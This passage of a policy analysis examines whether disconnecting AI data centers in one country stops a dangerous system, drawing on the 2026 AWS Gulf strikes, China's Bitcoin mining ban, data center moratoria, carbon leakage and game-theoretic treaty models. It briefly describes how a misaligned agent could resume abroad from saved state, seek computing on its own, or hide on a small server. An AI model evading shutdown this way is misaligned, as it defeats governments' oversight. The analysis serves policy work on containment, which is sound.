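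(100 − 5) ÷ (0.01 × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 kilometers

By this rule, Frankfurt could serve users in Abu Dhabi, about 5,000 kilometers away, but Virginia could not. For a chatbot the rule is probably too strict, since users who wait several seconds for a full answer would hardly notice another tenth of a second.

The model also divides computing by how much delay it can tolerate. It assumes that 5 percent must stay close to its users because it controls things like robots and safety-critical autonomous systems in real time. On AI servers, another 25 percent can wait for hours or run anywhere in the world, which leaves about 70 percent that can move within the 100-millisecond limit. The results don't depend much on these assumed shares. The main finding is that moving the computing could bring online more than 95 percent of the capacity that would otherwise be waiting for a grid connection in 2030. Cutting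 the limit to 50 milliseconds raises the share still waiting by only around 3 percent.

The paper covers where new buildings are sited, so a government can't use it to estimate how quickly work already running would leave. It does suggest that distance will keep little AI work in the country. Cable capacity is unlikely to keep much of it there either, because only about half of what companies have laid in submarine cables is in use. However, Qu and colleagues find a few routes that heavy traffic could fill, such as a ring of cable around the Caribbean.

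Long-running agents can run far from their users because nobody is waiting for each step. To move one, the operator needs its saved state, which includes a record of what the agent has done, its working files and its access to accounts. If the operator regularly saves this state in another location, the agent can resume abroad from the last saved point. It may repeat an action it completed after that point, such as a payment, so a careful operator checks first. Some systems the agent uses may also reject connections from a new country. A misaligned agent might seek computing abroad on its own.

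Large training runs need thousands of chips in one place with very fast connections between them. The operator regularly saves a checkpoint, a set of files from which training can resume. A checkpoint can be several times the size of the weights, but even 10 terabytes would cross the 10-gigabit link in a little over two hours. Finding a large enough free cluster is much harder. Ten sites with a thousand idle chips each can't easily take over a run that needs ten thousand, so the formula overstates how much training can move. The operator would have to wait for a cluster or stop another large run. Disconnection is therefore likely to interrupt a frontier training run for longer than a chatbot.

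### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, a war forced many companies to move their computing out of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain at short notice. The United States and Israel had begun air strikes on Iran on February 28. Within days, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of one or more data centers, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running. The drone strikes seriously impaired two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Standard recovery plans did not work because they rely on other zones in the same region, as TeleGeography points out. Virtual servers failed,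 as did storage, databases and many of the services that depend on them.

Several large banks in the Emirates had outages during the same days, but it was unclear at first whether the strikes had caused them (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank took 48 hours to restore its mobile banking and gave no cause (The National, *UAE banks and financial companies operating normally, Central Bank says*, 2026). A person familiar with the situation later told Reuters that the AWS outage had affected some banking operations.

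By March 3, AWS was urging customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions and to direct traffic away from the Middle East, according to a notice reproduced in w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). AWS suggested the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific, depending on each customer's needs for speed and data residency.

Companies that could follow this advice recovered quickly. The business news outlet EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat and the trading app Sarwa were working again within days, as affected services moved to AWS facilities in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM also moved its own website, and its staff restored missing data by hand from local systems.

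Many other customers stayed nearby in the first days. The security company Whisper Security (2026) counted about 8,300 web domains that had moved, of which 91 percent remained with AWS and 83 percent remained in the Emirates or Bahrain. Domain counts are a poor measure of computing, since a bank's domain and an abandoned blog's count equally, but these figures suggest that many customers first chose the nearest machines from the same supplier. More than 3,000 of the domains ended up in Bahrain, where drones disrupted service again later in March. AWS lost a second zone there in April, which made the whole region unavailable.

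Capacity nearby was tight. Amazon was trying to free and reserve as much of it as possible for customers, and told teams to shrink the company's own services to the minimum needed to support the migration, according to an internal memo quoted by Big Technology. CIO Insider's *AWS and Microsoft Azure to Transfer Workloads to India and Singapore* (2026) reports that cloud companies were also urgently looking for capacity in Mumbai, Chennai and other Indian cities.

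In early March, AWS expected to need at least a day to restore power and connectivity. At the end of April, it expected to need several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. In mid-September, it announced that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the three Emirati zones. Customers who had kept data only there had lost it. Most customers in Bahrain had moved before the region failed in April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), and AWS said in September that most customers affected since March had re-established their operations in other regions.

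The capacity model predicts this, because the Emirates and Bahrain are only two of AWS's several dozen regions and the others had room for the displaced work. But this is an easy test for the model, since much of that work was ordinary cloud computing, and spare servers are easier to find than spare AI chips. Amazon also counted customers rather than workloads, and it didn't say how long the slower customers took. There is better evidence that preparation helps. Companies with usable backups were out of service for days, while some without them lost their data for good.

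The Gulf could also take in AI workloads from facilities that other countries disconnect. Qu and colleagues name the Arabian Peninsula as one of the best places for new data centers, along with Canada and the Nordic countries, although their model leaves out the risk of attack. Despite that risk, construction was continuing in late October on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the region, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

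### Data-residency rules and chip export controls

Data-residency rules, such as those that keep a hospital's patient data in the country, can stop a workload from moving abroad even when spare chips and a fast connection are available there. Gulf states usually apply strict rules of this kind to customer data, so banks there would normally have been unable to follow AWS's advice.

The central bank of the Emirates quickly but only partly removed this obstacle. By March 10 it had issued short-term certificates that let banks move some data abroad, while no other Gulf state had made a similar change, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Unlock Blockchain reports that under this exception banks had to apply case by case to put their recovery systems abroad, and that the permanent policy stayed the same.

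A government that issues a disconnection order can make the same kind of exception, either for all lawful users or only for hospitals. The more users the exception covers, the more lawful work can move abroad. Residency rules usually don't cover foreign customers' data, so they have little effect on those customers. They also don't stop the agent in the opening case, because it can run abroad without the protected data.

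Most advanced chips come from American companies, so US export controls have the most influence over where the chips can go. A US rule from July 2026 lets eight American companies equip their data centers in the Emirates without an export license. The same exemption covers two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, until April 6, 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). After that, they will have to apply to the US Commerce Department for a license unless they have become American companies, and the rule doesn't specify what that involves.

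Export controls on chips apply mainly to shipments, so they do little in the first days after a disconnection, when the displaced work moves to chips that are already abroad. They matter more when a refuge state wants to build new capacity or when the operator wants to take its chips out of the disconnected building. American controls can still apply when a chip moves from one foreign country to another, but a host state would need the US government's help to use them against a refuge state.

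### How a legal order differs from an attack

In the Gulf, almost everyone involved wanted the work to resume elsewhere. Amazon helped its customers leave and suspended their bills, and the Emirati central bank made an exception to its rules. After a disconnection order, the host government would want the hospitals' work to resume but not the agent's. It could forbid the operator from restarting the agent abroad, but could enforce the ban only against people and property within its reach.

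An order also leaves the machines intact, so customers without a backup can recover their data later, and the government can let the facility reopen. Unlike a fire, an order can come with advance notice. Notice gives lawful customers time to copy their data, but also gives the agent's users time to copy theirs. The government could avoid this problem by disconnecting the agent's machines at once and giving everyone else in the building a few days, but it would have to know which machines those are. In the opening case, investigators have found the buildings but may not have identified the machines.

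The drones also damaged data centers in two neighboring countries, so some customers moved their work from one country at risk to another. If only one of the three governments in the opening case issues a disconnection order, data centers in the other two countries keep running, and many of the disconnected customers may already have accounts there. These customers could resume work abroad faster than customers did in the Gulf, and so could the agent, unless the operator or its home state prevents it.

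## What happened when computing was driven out of a place

Nobody has measured the leakage rate of a disconnection order against AI facilities, but governments have driven other kinds of computing off their territory, and some have stopped data center construction for months or years. China's June 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the best documented of these cases. It is also the closest to a disconnection, because it shut down machines that were already running.

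### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. The first miner to find it adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's shared ledger and earns newly issued coins. The network's total computing power, called the hashrate, is the number of guesses all the machines make per second. Researchers can estimate it from how quickly new blocks appear.

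The machines' locations are harder to determine. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance relies on data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. Members connect to a pool from internet addresses that usually indicate their country. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) uses data from four pools with about 37 percent of the network's computing power. Its update, *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), covers the first months after the ban, and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) continues the series to January 2022.

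| Share of world Bitcoin mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | near 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China lost much of its share of mining before the ban. That drop could have happened without miners leaving, because a country's share also falls when mining grows faster elsewhere.

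The shares after the ban are misleading in a different way, because a country's share rises when mining stops elsewhere. If every Chinese machine had stopped and none had moved, only 54 percent of the network would have remained, and the United States' share would have risen from 16.8 to 31 percent. Kazakhstan's would have reached 15 percent. Most of the rise in both countries' shares by August could therefore have occurred without any relocation. Absolute figures are a better guide, and they show that American mining grew from 26 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in June to 43 in August.

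### How long the interruption lasted and how much moved abroad

The world's mining power fell by 38 percent in June 2021, according to Rauchs, and reached a low of 57 EH/s on June 27. About six months later, on December 21, it had recovered to 194 EH/s, almost the level before the ban. In February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s.

Many Chinese miners were used to moving their machines every year from Xinjiang, where they used mainly coal power, to Sichuan for the cheap hydropower of the rainy season. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent to 61.1 percent during the 2020 rainy season.

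The leakage rate takes more work to estimate. Set the world total before the ban at 100, with 46 in China and 54 elsewhere. Around the end of the year, the total was again close to 100, but now with 21 in China and 79 elsewhere. Other countries had gained 25, which is

25 ÷ 46 ≈ 54 percent

of China's former mining. The remaining 46 percent was running in China despite the ban. If that part is left out because it escaped the ban, other countries had replaced all of the mining that China actually stopped.

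Some of their growth would have come anyway. American mining had already increased by about 2 EH/s a month between January and June 2021. At that pace it would have added about 15 EH/s by January 2022, a third of the 45 it actually added. If the same share applies to other countries, about two thirds of the mining that China stopped resumed abroad because of the ban. This estimate is rough because it assumes steady growth and extends the American trend to everyone else, but a leakage rate between two thirds and 100 percent fits the data.

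The ban could increase mining abroad even where no Chinese machines arrived. Bitcoin issues new coins at a nearly fixed rate, however many machines compete for them. When Chinese miners stopped, miners elsewhere earned more per machine and had a reason to buy more. The Cambridge figures measure computing power and don't track individual machines, so they can't distinguish relocated equipment from this kind of replacement. Relocation and replacement are equally bad for a government that wants to reduce an activity worldwide.

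### Mining that went into hiding

Reported mining in China was close to zero in July and August 2021, but in September it was back at 30 EH/s, 22 percent of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers it unlikely that miners found or built hidden sites on that scale in one month. It attributes the jump to the many miners who had kept running and disguised their location through virtual private networks or foreign proxy servers, then switched to faster proxies in China once they felt safer. Miners need fast connections because a block that reaches the network late may earn nothing.

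The Cambridge totals support this explanation. They imply that mining outside China fell from about 121 EH/s in August to 106 in September, even though mining in Kazakhstan was still growing. This is probably because roughly 15 EH/s of the August figure came from Chinese machines that appeared to be abroad. Cambridge's data attributed 4.7 percent of the world total to Ireland in August and 2 percent in January, though Cambridge knows of no meaningful mining there.

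The first measurements after the ban therefore exaggerated how completely mining had stopped in China and how quickly it had moved abroad. The later measurements also have weaknesses, since one pool stopped reporting in November 2021 and some miners were probably still using foreign proxies in January.

Even so, hidden mining in January equaled nearly half of China's share before the ban. Miners avoided detection by spreading their machines across small sites and using off-grid electricity. The simple argument against acting alone doesn't account for this outcome, because it assumes that any work that resumes will do so abroad.

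### Kazakhstan's grid and its change of policy

Kazakhstan's parliament legalized cryptocurrency mining in 2020 and created favorable conditions for the industry, according to bne IntelliNews. The country also had cheap coal power and bordered China.

Electricity demand in Kazakhstan normally grew by 1 or 2 percent a year. In 2021 it grew by about 8 percent, or 1,000 to 1,200 megawatts, which the energy minister attributed to cryptocurrency mining (CoinDesk, *Kazakhstan's Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages*, 2021). The government confirmed a power shortage at a briefing in September (Government of Kazakhstan, 2021). From October, six regions had blackouts, and the grid operator, KEGOC, announced that it would ration power to the 50 registered miners, who used about 600 megawatts (Data Center Dynamics, 2021).

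Emergency shutdowns at three power plants also contributed. They removed more than 1,000 megawatts of generation in the same autumn, according to Forkast. That was about as much as the miners had added in demand. KEGOC blamed both the miners and the shutdowns. A grid with more reserve capacity might have coped with either one.

Registered miners were also easier to ration than unregistered ones. Officials estimated that illegal farms might use up to twice as much electricity as registered ones (Fortune (2021)), and the deputy energy minister said that most of the unregistered miners had recently come from China, according to The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan’s Power Shortages* (2021). These miners strained the grid and earned the state little. Officials still preferred regulation to a ban and turned to Russia for extra power.

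Kazakhstan's government soon stopped tolerating the miners. It raised taxes on mining and began to close unregistered farms. In January 2022, protests led to a week-long internet shutdown, which forced miners to stop. Later that month, the authorities cut all electricity for mining until January 31, a local miner told Forkast. Reported mining in Kazakhstan fell from a peak of 27 EH/s in October 2021 to 25 EH/s in January.

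That decline was small, and the world total kept rising because other countries, especially the United States, were expanding faster. As happened in Kazakhstan, a country that takes in displaced computing can turn against it within months if it bears the burdens but receives little of the income. But that doesn't protect the country that acted first while the work can still move to other countries.

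### Johor after Singapore's pause

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when existing ones used 7 percent of its electricity, and lifted the pause in January 2022 (Fortune, 2025). The government issued no formal rule at first. Developers found they couldn't get permits, and several agencies acknowledged the pause only in late 2020, according to BeBeez.

Johor, the Malaysian state just across the border from Singapore, had 10 megawatts of data center capacity at the start of 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,500 megawatts, according to a DC Byte figure reported in w.media's *Johor*. Market analysts at DC Byte (2024) attribute much of the growth to spillover from Singapore.

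The comparison is less dramatic than it looks. The 1,500 megawatts include sites that were still under construction, that developers had only committed to build, or that were in early planning. Much of the growth also came after Singapore had lifted its pause. The Chinese data center company GDS broke ground on its Johor campus in April 2022, and ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush for computing later that year. Johor also had plenty of land, cheap power and a direct cable connection to Singapore, advantages that Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) lists alongside the moratorium.

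Singapore continued its restrictions in another form, allowing only 60 megawatts of new capacity a year after 2022, according to an industry account in MetProperty's *Johor Emerges as Data Centre Hotspot as Singapore Hits Capacity Wall*. At that rate, Singapore would need 25 years to build what Johor had built or planned by 2024. Some of Johor's growth was therefore surely displaced from Singapore, but nobody has estimated how much Singapore would have built without the limits, and its shortage of land and power would have capped the amount anyway.

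Most of the work already in Singapore had no reason to leave. The city is still the region's main location for critical services and services that need very fast responses, according to w.media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI*. A disconnection order would remove that advantage, because it would stop those services too.

### The New York and Texas pauses of 2026

On July 14, 2026, New York imposed a moratorium of up to one year on building data centers that use 50 megawatts or more (CNA's *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*). Critics warned that developers would build elsewhere, but this would be hard to verify. New York had 205 megawatts in operation and 9,797 planned, while Texas had 98,633 planned (Getlen, 2026, *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*). If every planned New York project moved to Texas, the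 planned total in Texas would rise by only about a tenth, which ordinary growth could easily conceal.

Texas began its own pause three weeks later, on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott stopped new grid connections for data centers of at least 75 megawatts. On September 21 he extended the pause to all state permits. Analysts at BloombergNEF estimated that the pause put almost 50 gigawatts at risk, about a fifth of all planned US capacity, according to Infobae's *Texas bloquea todos los permisos para centros de datos* (2026).

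Little of that capacity seems to have left. The state's environmental agency resumed normal permit reviews on November 16, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Developers then hurried to get approvals before January, when a new governor who has promised her own moratorium takes office (Tom's Hardware, *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*). Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected her policies to raise costs more than shrink the pipeline of Texas projects (The Daily Upside, *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*).

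Construction plans are a poor measure of displacement. Data centers and other large users had asked to connect 474 gigawatts to the Texas grid, more than five times its record demand, and the state's chief utility regulator said that much of this would never arrive. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate of 25 gigawatts under construction. Developers often apply in several places for one project. If they drop the Texas application and keep another, the project seems to have moved, even if they never intended to build in Texas.

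The New Republic argues that restrictions could push American companies to build in Latin America. The investments it cites, such as a Google data center in Uruguay from 2024, predate the pauses and so can't be a response to them, but they do show that companies already have alternatives abroad. The Insider's *После выборов регулирование дата-центров в США стало политикой штатов* reports that an independent review for Colorado Springs found almost no national data on what different approaches to regulating data centers achieve. Displacement has been widely predicted in 2026 but not measured, with New York's pause only a few months old and the Texas permit freeze over after eight weeks.

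### What data-transfer rules did to investment

A better controlled study, *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026), examines laws that pull computing into a country. It covers rules on sending personal data abroad in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. By 2024, 71 of them had adopted rules at least as strict as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The study compares data center openings before and after a country adopted such rules with openings in countries that had not yet adopted them or never did.

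In countries whose industries are closer to consumers, and so handle more personal data, about 1.3 more data centers opened each year after the rules tightened, an increase of a third. Across all countries, the estimated increase was 0.7 a year, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect.

The design does more than the accounts of Johor to separate out growth that would have happened anyway. Countries that later adopted the rules were not already seeing faster growth than the others. Openings of cryptocurrency facilities, which store little personal data, did not change after countries adopted the rules, so a general push to attract data centers is an unlikely explanation.

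Kässi and Lehdonvirta also found no decline in openings in neighboring countries. This is only weak evidence that the new data centers were additional rather than moved from elsewhere, because the test can't detect losses in distant regions. They argue that long network delays make such distant moves unlikely. However, under the 100-millisecond limit that Qu and colleagues use, a data center can be more than 7,000 kilometers from its users, so some of the investment may have been diverted from other continents.

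For a state considering a disconnection order, the study suggests that legal rules can keep some computing in place, but the effect is slow and occurs mainly in larger consumer markets. The study counts new sites and does not measure their capacity, so a small hall and a large campus each count as one data center.

### Carbon leakage as a benchmark

Climate economists have studied leakage for decades. When a country makes its companies pay for their carbon emissions, some production moves to countries that don't. The carbon leakage rate is the share of the domestic cut in emissions that is offset by increases abroad. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed this research. Estimates from 25 modeling studies ranged from −8 to 90 percent, with an average of 27 percent. A negative rate means that emissions abroad fell too, for instance because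 cleaner technology spread.

Studies of observed effects find even less movement in goods. Three studies of international trade, taken together, show no significant effect from emissions trading. Evidence is firmer that companies shifted investment, particularly in industries with little fixed capital to leave behind. Justin Caron described the extent of leakage in the subtitle of *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage* (2022) as "some, but not too much, probably".

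These rates are well below full displacement for reasons that mostly don't apply to a disconnection. A carbon price makes production somewhat more expensive but leaves it legal, and for many companies it is a small part of total costs. European industries also received many of their emission permits for free. A steel plant can't move, its products are costly to ship, and customers don't treat foreign goods as perfect substitutes. Many models also hold capital in place, so they leave out the movement of investment found in later studies.

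Leakage is higher where these obstacles are weaker. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) estimates that if Denmark taxed carbon without other countries doing the same, higher emissions abroad would cancel about 70 percent of its reduction. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) finds that the leakage rate depends on a country's size and openness to trade, and concludes that it could be higher than earlier estimates.

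Electricity is the closest comparison to AI computing, because it travels by wire and buyers can't tell where it came from. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives the example of a Dutch carbon price on power stations. If the Netherlands imports the missing electricity and other European countries burn more fuel to supply it, the leakage rate is 100 percent. A small host state is in much the same position if its operator can move the work to idle chips in neighboring countries.

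Leakage also depends on how many countries take part. Chen and colleagues find that covering another ten percentage points of world emissions lowers the modeled leakage rate by almost five points. In one model they review, leakage from lost competitiveness is 28 percent if the European Union acts without China and 3 percent if China joins. Adding one large partner can therefore reduce leakage more than adding many small ones.

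### From mining machines to AI chips

When mining machines in China stopped, miners elsewhere had almost no idle machines to switch on, because an idle machine earns nothing. The spare-capacity formula gives zero at full utilization, and the network did have to wait for machines to be shipped, repaired or built. If an AI operator has enough idle chips abroad, disconnecting its facilities in one country would gain only hours, compared with the six months gained by China's ban.

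AI work that doesn't fit on idle chips would probably take longer to recover than mining did. A mining machine is small, needs only electricity and a slow internet connection, and works as well alone as in a row of thousands. Large AI jobs need many scarce, export-controlled chips linked together in one place, with heavy cooling and a lot of power. Miners could send their machines to countries with cheap electricity, but few countries could quickly connect a displaced AI cluster.

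Kazakhstan's grid ran short of power after failures at its power plants and a rise in demand of 1,000 to 1,200 megawatts. Six buildings of a single AI campus in Abilene, Texas, amount to 618 megawatts, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Kern cites. That is more than half of Kazakhstan's increase. A country that takes in displaced work on chips it already has would see little change in its power supply, but one that has to house new clusters could face Kazakhstan's choice between supplying the newcomers and supplying its own residents.

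Miners also had no customers to serve and no data to bring along. The agent in the opening case is closer to them than to a hospital in that respect, and it could hide as some of them did. An operator can't conceal a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts, but could conceal an eight-chip server, which uses about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three homes. When China banned mining without waiting for other countries, it failed to find machines with a fifth of the world's mining power. A government that shuts down one building may therefore have to look for the agent's next copy at home as well as abroad.

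## When acting alone pays and when it does not

The simple argument against acting alone assumes that the other host states will not follow. Whether they would depends on what they gain or lose by following, and a small model can show how. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Five host states each have a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity and run it at 80 percent utilization. By the spare-capacity formula, four of them can absorb all the work of a fifth that disconnects its facilities. A dangerous system is running in all five. Each government either acts, by issuing a disconnection order, or abstains, with these consequences:

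- Ending the threat is worth 100 to each state, whether or not it acted.
- Acting costs a state 30 if any other state abstains, and 10 if all five act. The first-mover cost is therefore 20.
- A state that is the only one to abstain gains 40 in displaced business. If several states abstain, they gain nothing, on the assumption that they compete the profit away.

The 30 stands for everything a state loses by acting while others abstain, from interrupted services to retaliation. A state that acts alone loses 30 and gains nothing, because the work resumes in the other four countries, so its payoff is −30. If all five act, each gets 100 − 10 = 90.

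Acting together is clearly better, but the last state to decide could let the other four pay and take their business.

### Would the last state join?

Suppose four states have acted. The fifth gets 90 if it joins them. If it abstains, the amount it gets depends on how much of the harm can continue in a single refuge state.

The agent in the opening case may need only one server, so the whole threat remains if even one state keeps its facilities connected. If the other four states have acted, the fifth would gain 40 in business by abstaining but suffer the full harm of 90, so it joins. If fewer than four others have acted, a state that joins them loses 30 and achieves nothing. Each state therefore wants to act if all the others will, and to abstain otherwise. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes: all five states act, or none does.

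Other systems, such as one that runs millions of copies to write fraudulent messages, do more harm the more computing they have. The five states were using 80 percent of world capacity, and a single state that stays connected can run at most its own 20 percent, or a quarter of the work. If harm is proportional to the work still running, the other four states' orders have already removed 75 of the 100. The fifth state gets 75 + 40 = 115 by abstaining, so it stays out.

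| Other states that act | One refuge keeps all the harm alive: act | Abstain | Harm proportional to work: act | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 1 | −30 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | −30 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | −30 | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| 4 | 90 | 40 | 90 | 115 |

With proportional harm, a state does better by abstaining in every row, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. No state acts and each gets 0, although each would have got 90 if all had acted.

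The game changes type where the last state is indifferent between joining and abstaining. If a lone refuge preserves a share *h* of the harm, abstaining yields 100(1 − *h*) + 40, which equals the 90 from joining when *h* is 0.5. Above 50 percent the last state joins, because the remaining harm would lower its payoff by more than the 50 it gains by abstaining (40 in business plus the 10 it would lose by joining). Below 50 percent it stays out. The fifth state therefore has less reason to issue its own order the more the first four achieve.

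Economists know this distinction from the theory of public goods, which are benefits that everyone receives whether or not they contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, contrasted the usual summation rule, under which contributions add up, with a weakest-link rule, under which everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. He showed that people hold back much less under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can rely on others to make up the shortfall. Experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this. Stopping an agent that needs only one server is a weakest-link problem, while reducing a harm that grows with the amount of computing is closer to summation.

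*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) applies the same distinction to the decision whether to let an AI system start designing its own successors when a rival has the same choice. Some participants at an AI safety event in October 2026 called this a prisoner's dilemma, and others objected. According to Conitzer, it can be one if the risks from the two parties add up, but otherwise it is a stag hunt, another name for an assurance game.

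### A larger threat can change the game

The size of the threat matters as well as the share of it that survives. If harm remains proportional to that share but ending the harm is worth 250 to each state instead of 100, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Once one state has acted, a second has reason to follow, because its order removes 62.5 of harm at a cost of 30. The last state also joins, because staying out would save it 50 but leave it with 62.5 of harm.

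At 150, once one state has acted, each further order removes 37.5 of harm, which is worth the 30, but the last state still prefers to stay out. The game can reach an equilibrium in which four states act and one remains a refuge, and each state would like to be the refuge.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar shift in a model of two states that either race to build superintelligence or pause. They assumed that racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both. If the states believe such a catastrophe would do them little harm, they race. At a higher level of perceived harm, each is willing to pause if the other does, and at the highest level, each prefers to pause even if the other races. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on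 superintelligence. But Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that the race is closer to a trust problem than to a prisoner's dilemma.

The last step in that model doesn't carry over to disconnection. Leaving a race lowers the risk somewhat even if the rival continues, because there is one fewer racer. But a state that disconnects its facilities alone may not lower the risk at all, because the same work may restart abroad. In the five-state model, acting alone yields −30 however large the threat is.

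### What a treaty can do in a prisoner's dilemma

Governments often respond to a prisoner's dilemma by signing a treaty, but joining is voluntary and no third party can enforce the terms. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) centers on this difficulty. A treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds that such treaties improve little on having no treaty when many countries share the resource.

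A worked example from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, shows how little a treaty can improve on having none. Ten identical countries can reduce a shared pollutant. Each has a net benefit of 3,800 without a treaty and would have 20,000 if all cooperated. When three have signed, each signatory gets 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by signing, so it stays out. The three-member treaty achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain.

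The same test gives a similar answer for the five hosts with proportional harm and a threat worth 100. Three states that agree to act get 20 each, while the two outsiders get 50 each. If one of the three left, the remaining two would lose 5 each by continuing, so they would withdraw their orders and everyone would return to 0. This makes their threat to withdraw credible, which keeps the three together. A fourth member would get 45, less than the 50 it gets outside. The stable treaty therefore has three members and leaves half the harm in place.

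The limit of three does not apply to every problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. For some problems even three are too many, while for others 200 can sustain it. In the assurance game, all five hosts can sustain full cooperation because none of them wants to leave, but they have difficulty starting it.

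### How confident a state has to be

Take the assurance game and suppose that the five governments decide at the same moment. Let *p* be the chance that all four others act. A state that acts gets 90 if they do and −30 if they don't. A state that abstains gets 40 if they do and 0 if they don't. Acting is better when

90*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 40*p*

which simplifies to *p* > 0.375. A government doesn't have to think it likely that everyone else will act. A little more than one chance in three is enough, because success is worth so much more than failure costs.

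That is still a demanding condition, because it applies to all four states at once. If they decide independently and are equally likely to act, each must act with a probability of at least 0.375 to the power of one quarter, or about 78 percent. The required figure rises with the number of hosts:

| Host states in total | Chance needed for all the others together | Chance needed for each of them |
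|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 38% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 61% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 78% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 90% |
| 20 | 37.5% | 95% |

In the opening case, which has three hosts, a government will act only if it believes that each of the other two is somewhat more likely than not to act. If there were twenty hosts, a few doubtful governments would be enough to stop everyone from acting.

Real governments don't decide independently, because they read the same incident reports and talk to each other. If one is convinced, the others probably are too. In the extreme case, where the other four always make the same choice, a 38 percent chance that each will disconnect is enough to justify acting, even with five hosts. So 78 percent is near the highest chance a state would need.

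Governments can also see each other's orders and act one after another. If four states have acted, the fifth joins, because its payoff is 90 if it joins and 40 if it doesn't. The fourth can foresee this, so it joins once three have acted, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier state. In an assurance game with known payoffs, the first state can therefore act safely, and it is exposed mainly in the time before the others follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, going first in public doesn't help, because the last state abstains anyway.

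This chain depends on how well each government knows the others' payoffs. If one of them expects, without the others knowing, to earn 100 as the refuge instead of 40, it won't join, and a first mover that counted on it is left with −30. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied weakest-link goods when each participant knows only its own costs. They found several possible equilibria, and even the best was inefficient. A short chain helps here too, because a government can learn far more about two neighbors than about nineteen.

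### When nobody knows how many copies are left

The assurance game assumes that five orders are certain to end the threat. Investigators will rarely be able to promise that, because some copies may be hidden, as much of China's Bitcoin mining was after the ban.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, studied a close parallel: whether fear of a climate catastrophe would make countries cooperate. If everyone knows exactly how much they must cut emissions to avoid it, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, a country that drops out brings the catastrophe on itself. Countries then only need to coordinate, and in Barrett's phrase "nature herself enforces an agreement". If nobody knows where the threshold lies, dropping out only makes catastrophe somewhat more likely, so countries are again tempted to drop out.

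In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this on 400 students in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. The game made no mention of climate. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost €15. Each student also had a separate €20, so nobody could go home in debt. The students first announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding pledge of their own, then chose how much to give.

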